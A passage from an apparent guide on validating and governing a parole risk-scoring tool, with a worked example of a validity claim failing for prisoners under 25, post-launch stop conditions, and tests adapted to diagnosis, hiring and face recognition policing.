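- **Raised by:** a defence lawyer hired to write the countercase.
- **Why it matters:** the score could lead to refusals without appearing in any stated reason.
- **Answer:** remove the original hearing date from the file, and test the effect with practice cases.
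- **Remaining risk:** members may work out the date from the length of the sentence.
- **Reopen if:** refusals of prisoners with ordinary dates rise by more than 5 points after launch.

### A claim that fails

Suppose the tool passes overall but the results differ by age:

| | Released | Low scorers | Low scorers who offended | Share, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Under 25** | 600 | 300 | 33 | 11.0% (7.5–14.5%) |
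| **25 and over** | 3,100 | 2,512 | 115 | 4.6% (3.8–5.4%) |
| **Everyone** | 3,700 | 2,812 | 148 | 5.3% (4.4–6.1%) |

The local validity claim fails for prisoners under 25 because even the lower end of their interval is above 7%. The head of research cannot sign it, and the board should not raise the pass mark after seeing the result. The board can instead narrow the top claim to prisoners aged 25 and over and leave younger prisoners' hearings on their ordinary dates.

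The board then has to check the error claim again for the smaller group. Of the 3,100 older prisoners, 280 offended, and the tool had flagged 165 of those 280. Its sensitivity is 59%, with an interval from 53% to 65%, so the claim still passes.

Of the 300 younger low scorers, 267 did not offend, and narrowing the use will deny prisoners like them the chance of an earlier hearing. The provider could set a stricter cut-off for this age group, but would have to test it on new records, because it would have used the old ones to choose the cut-off.

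Some failures stop the launch. If the drill shows that only the provider can switch the tool off, the state has to change the contract before launch. If the target claim fails, the error and local validity claims fail too, because both rely on arrest records.

### Stop conditions after launch

Approval rests on evidence that can go out of date. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes systems in which monitoring can trigger new safety evaluations. The director of the prison service suspends the parole tool if any of the following happens:

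1. Anyone delays a hearing or refuses parole because of a score.
2. The provider changes the model, or the police change how they record violence.
3. The share of prisoners with low scores moves more than 5 points from its level in the test.
4. Of the first 1,000 low scorers released after early hearings, 14 or more are arrested for violence within six months.
5. Two years pass without a new approval.

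The fourth condition is needed because full results take three years. Suppose the old records show eight such arrests per 1,000 low scorers within six months. If that rate stayed the same, 14 or more arrests per 1,000 would occur by chance about 3% of the time, so a false alarm is unlikely. If the true rate doubled, the rule would detect it almost three times in four. With about 1,000 such releases a year and six months of follow-up, the count would be complete after 18 months, in time for the decision on renewal.

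### Requirements for the other three fields

The same seven claims apply to diagnosis, personnel selection and policing, but the tests have to fit each use and cover more than the software. Bloomfield and Rushby cite an analysis of a face recognition system in criminal justice that found previously unrecognised hazards in how people and institutions used it. The table gives one example for each field.

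| Use | Reliability test | Limit on autonomy | Accountability record |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diagnosis:** software reports normal chest X-rays | Specialists re-read a random sample of cleared X-rays from the hospital's own scanners and count the abnormal ones | It may clear only adults' X-rays from approved scanners; a radiologist reads the rest | The image, software version and score, the re-reading results, and the doctor who answers for cleared cases |
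| **Personnel selection:** software ranks job applications | The employer compares scores with later job performance, including that of some randomly chosen hires from below the cut-off | It may invite applicants but not reject them, and recruiters fill some interview places without seeing scores | The job criteria, the score, what the recruiter opened, and the reason sent to the applicant |
| **Policing:** cameras compare faces in a crowd with a watchlist | Volunteers walk past the force's own cameras; testers count missed and false matches for each group | An alert may prompt an officer to check someone's identity, but an arrest needs independent evidence | The reason for the watchlist entry, both images, the threshold, the officer's decision and the result of every stop |
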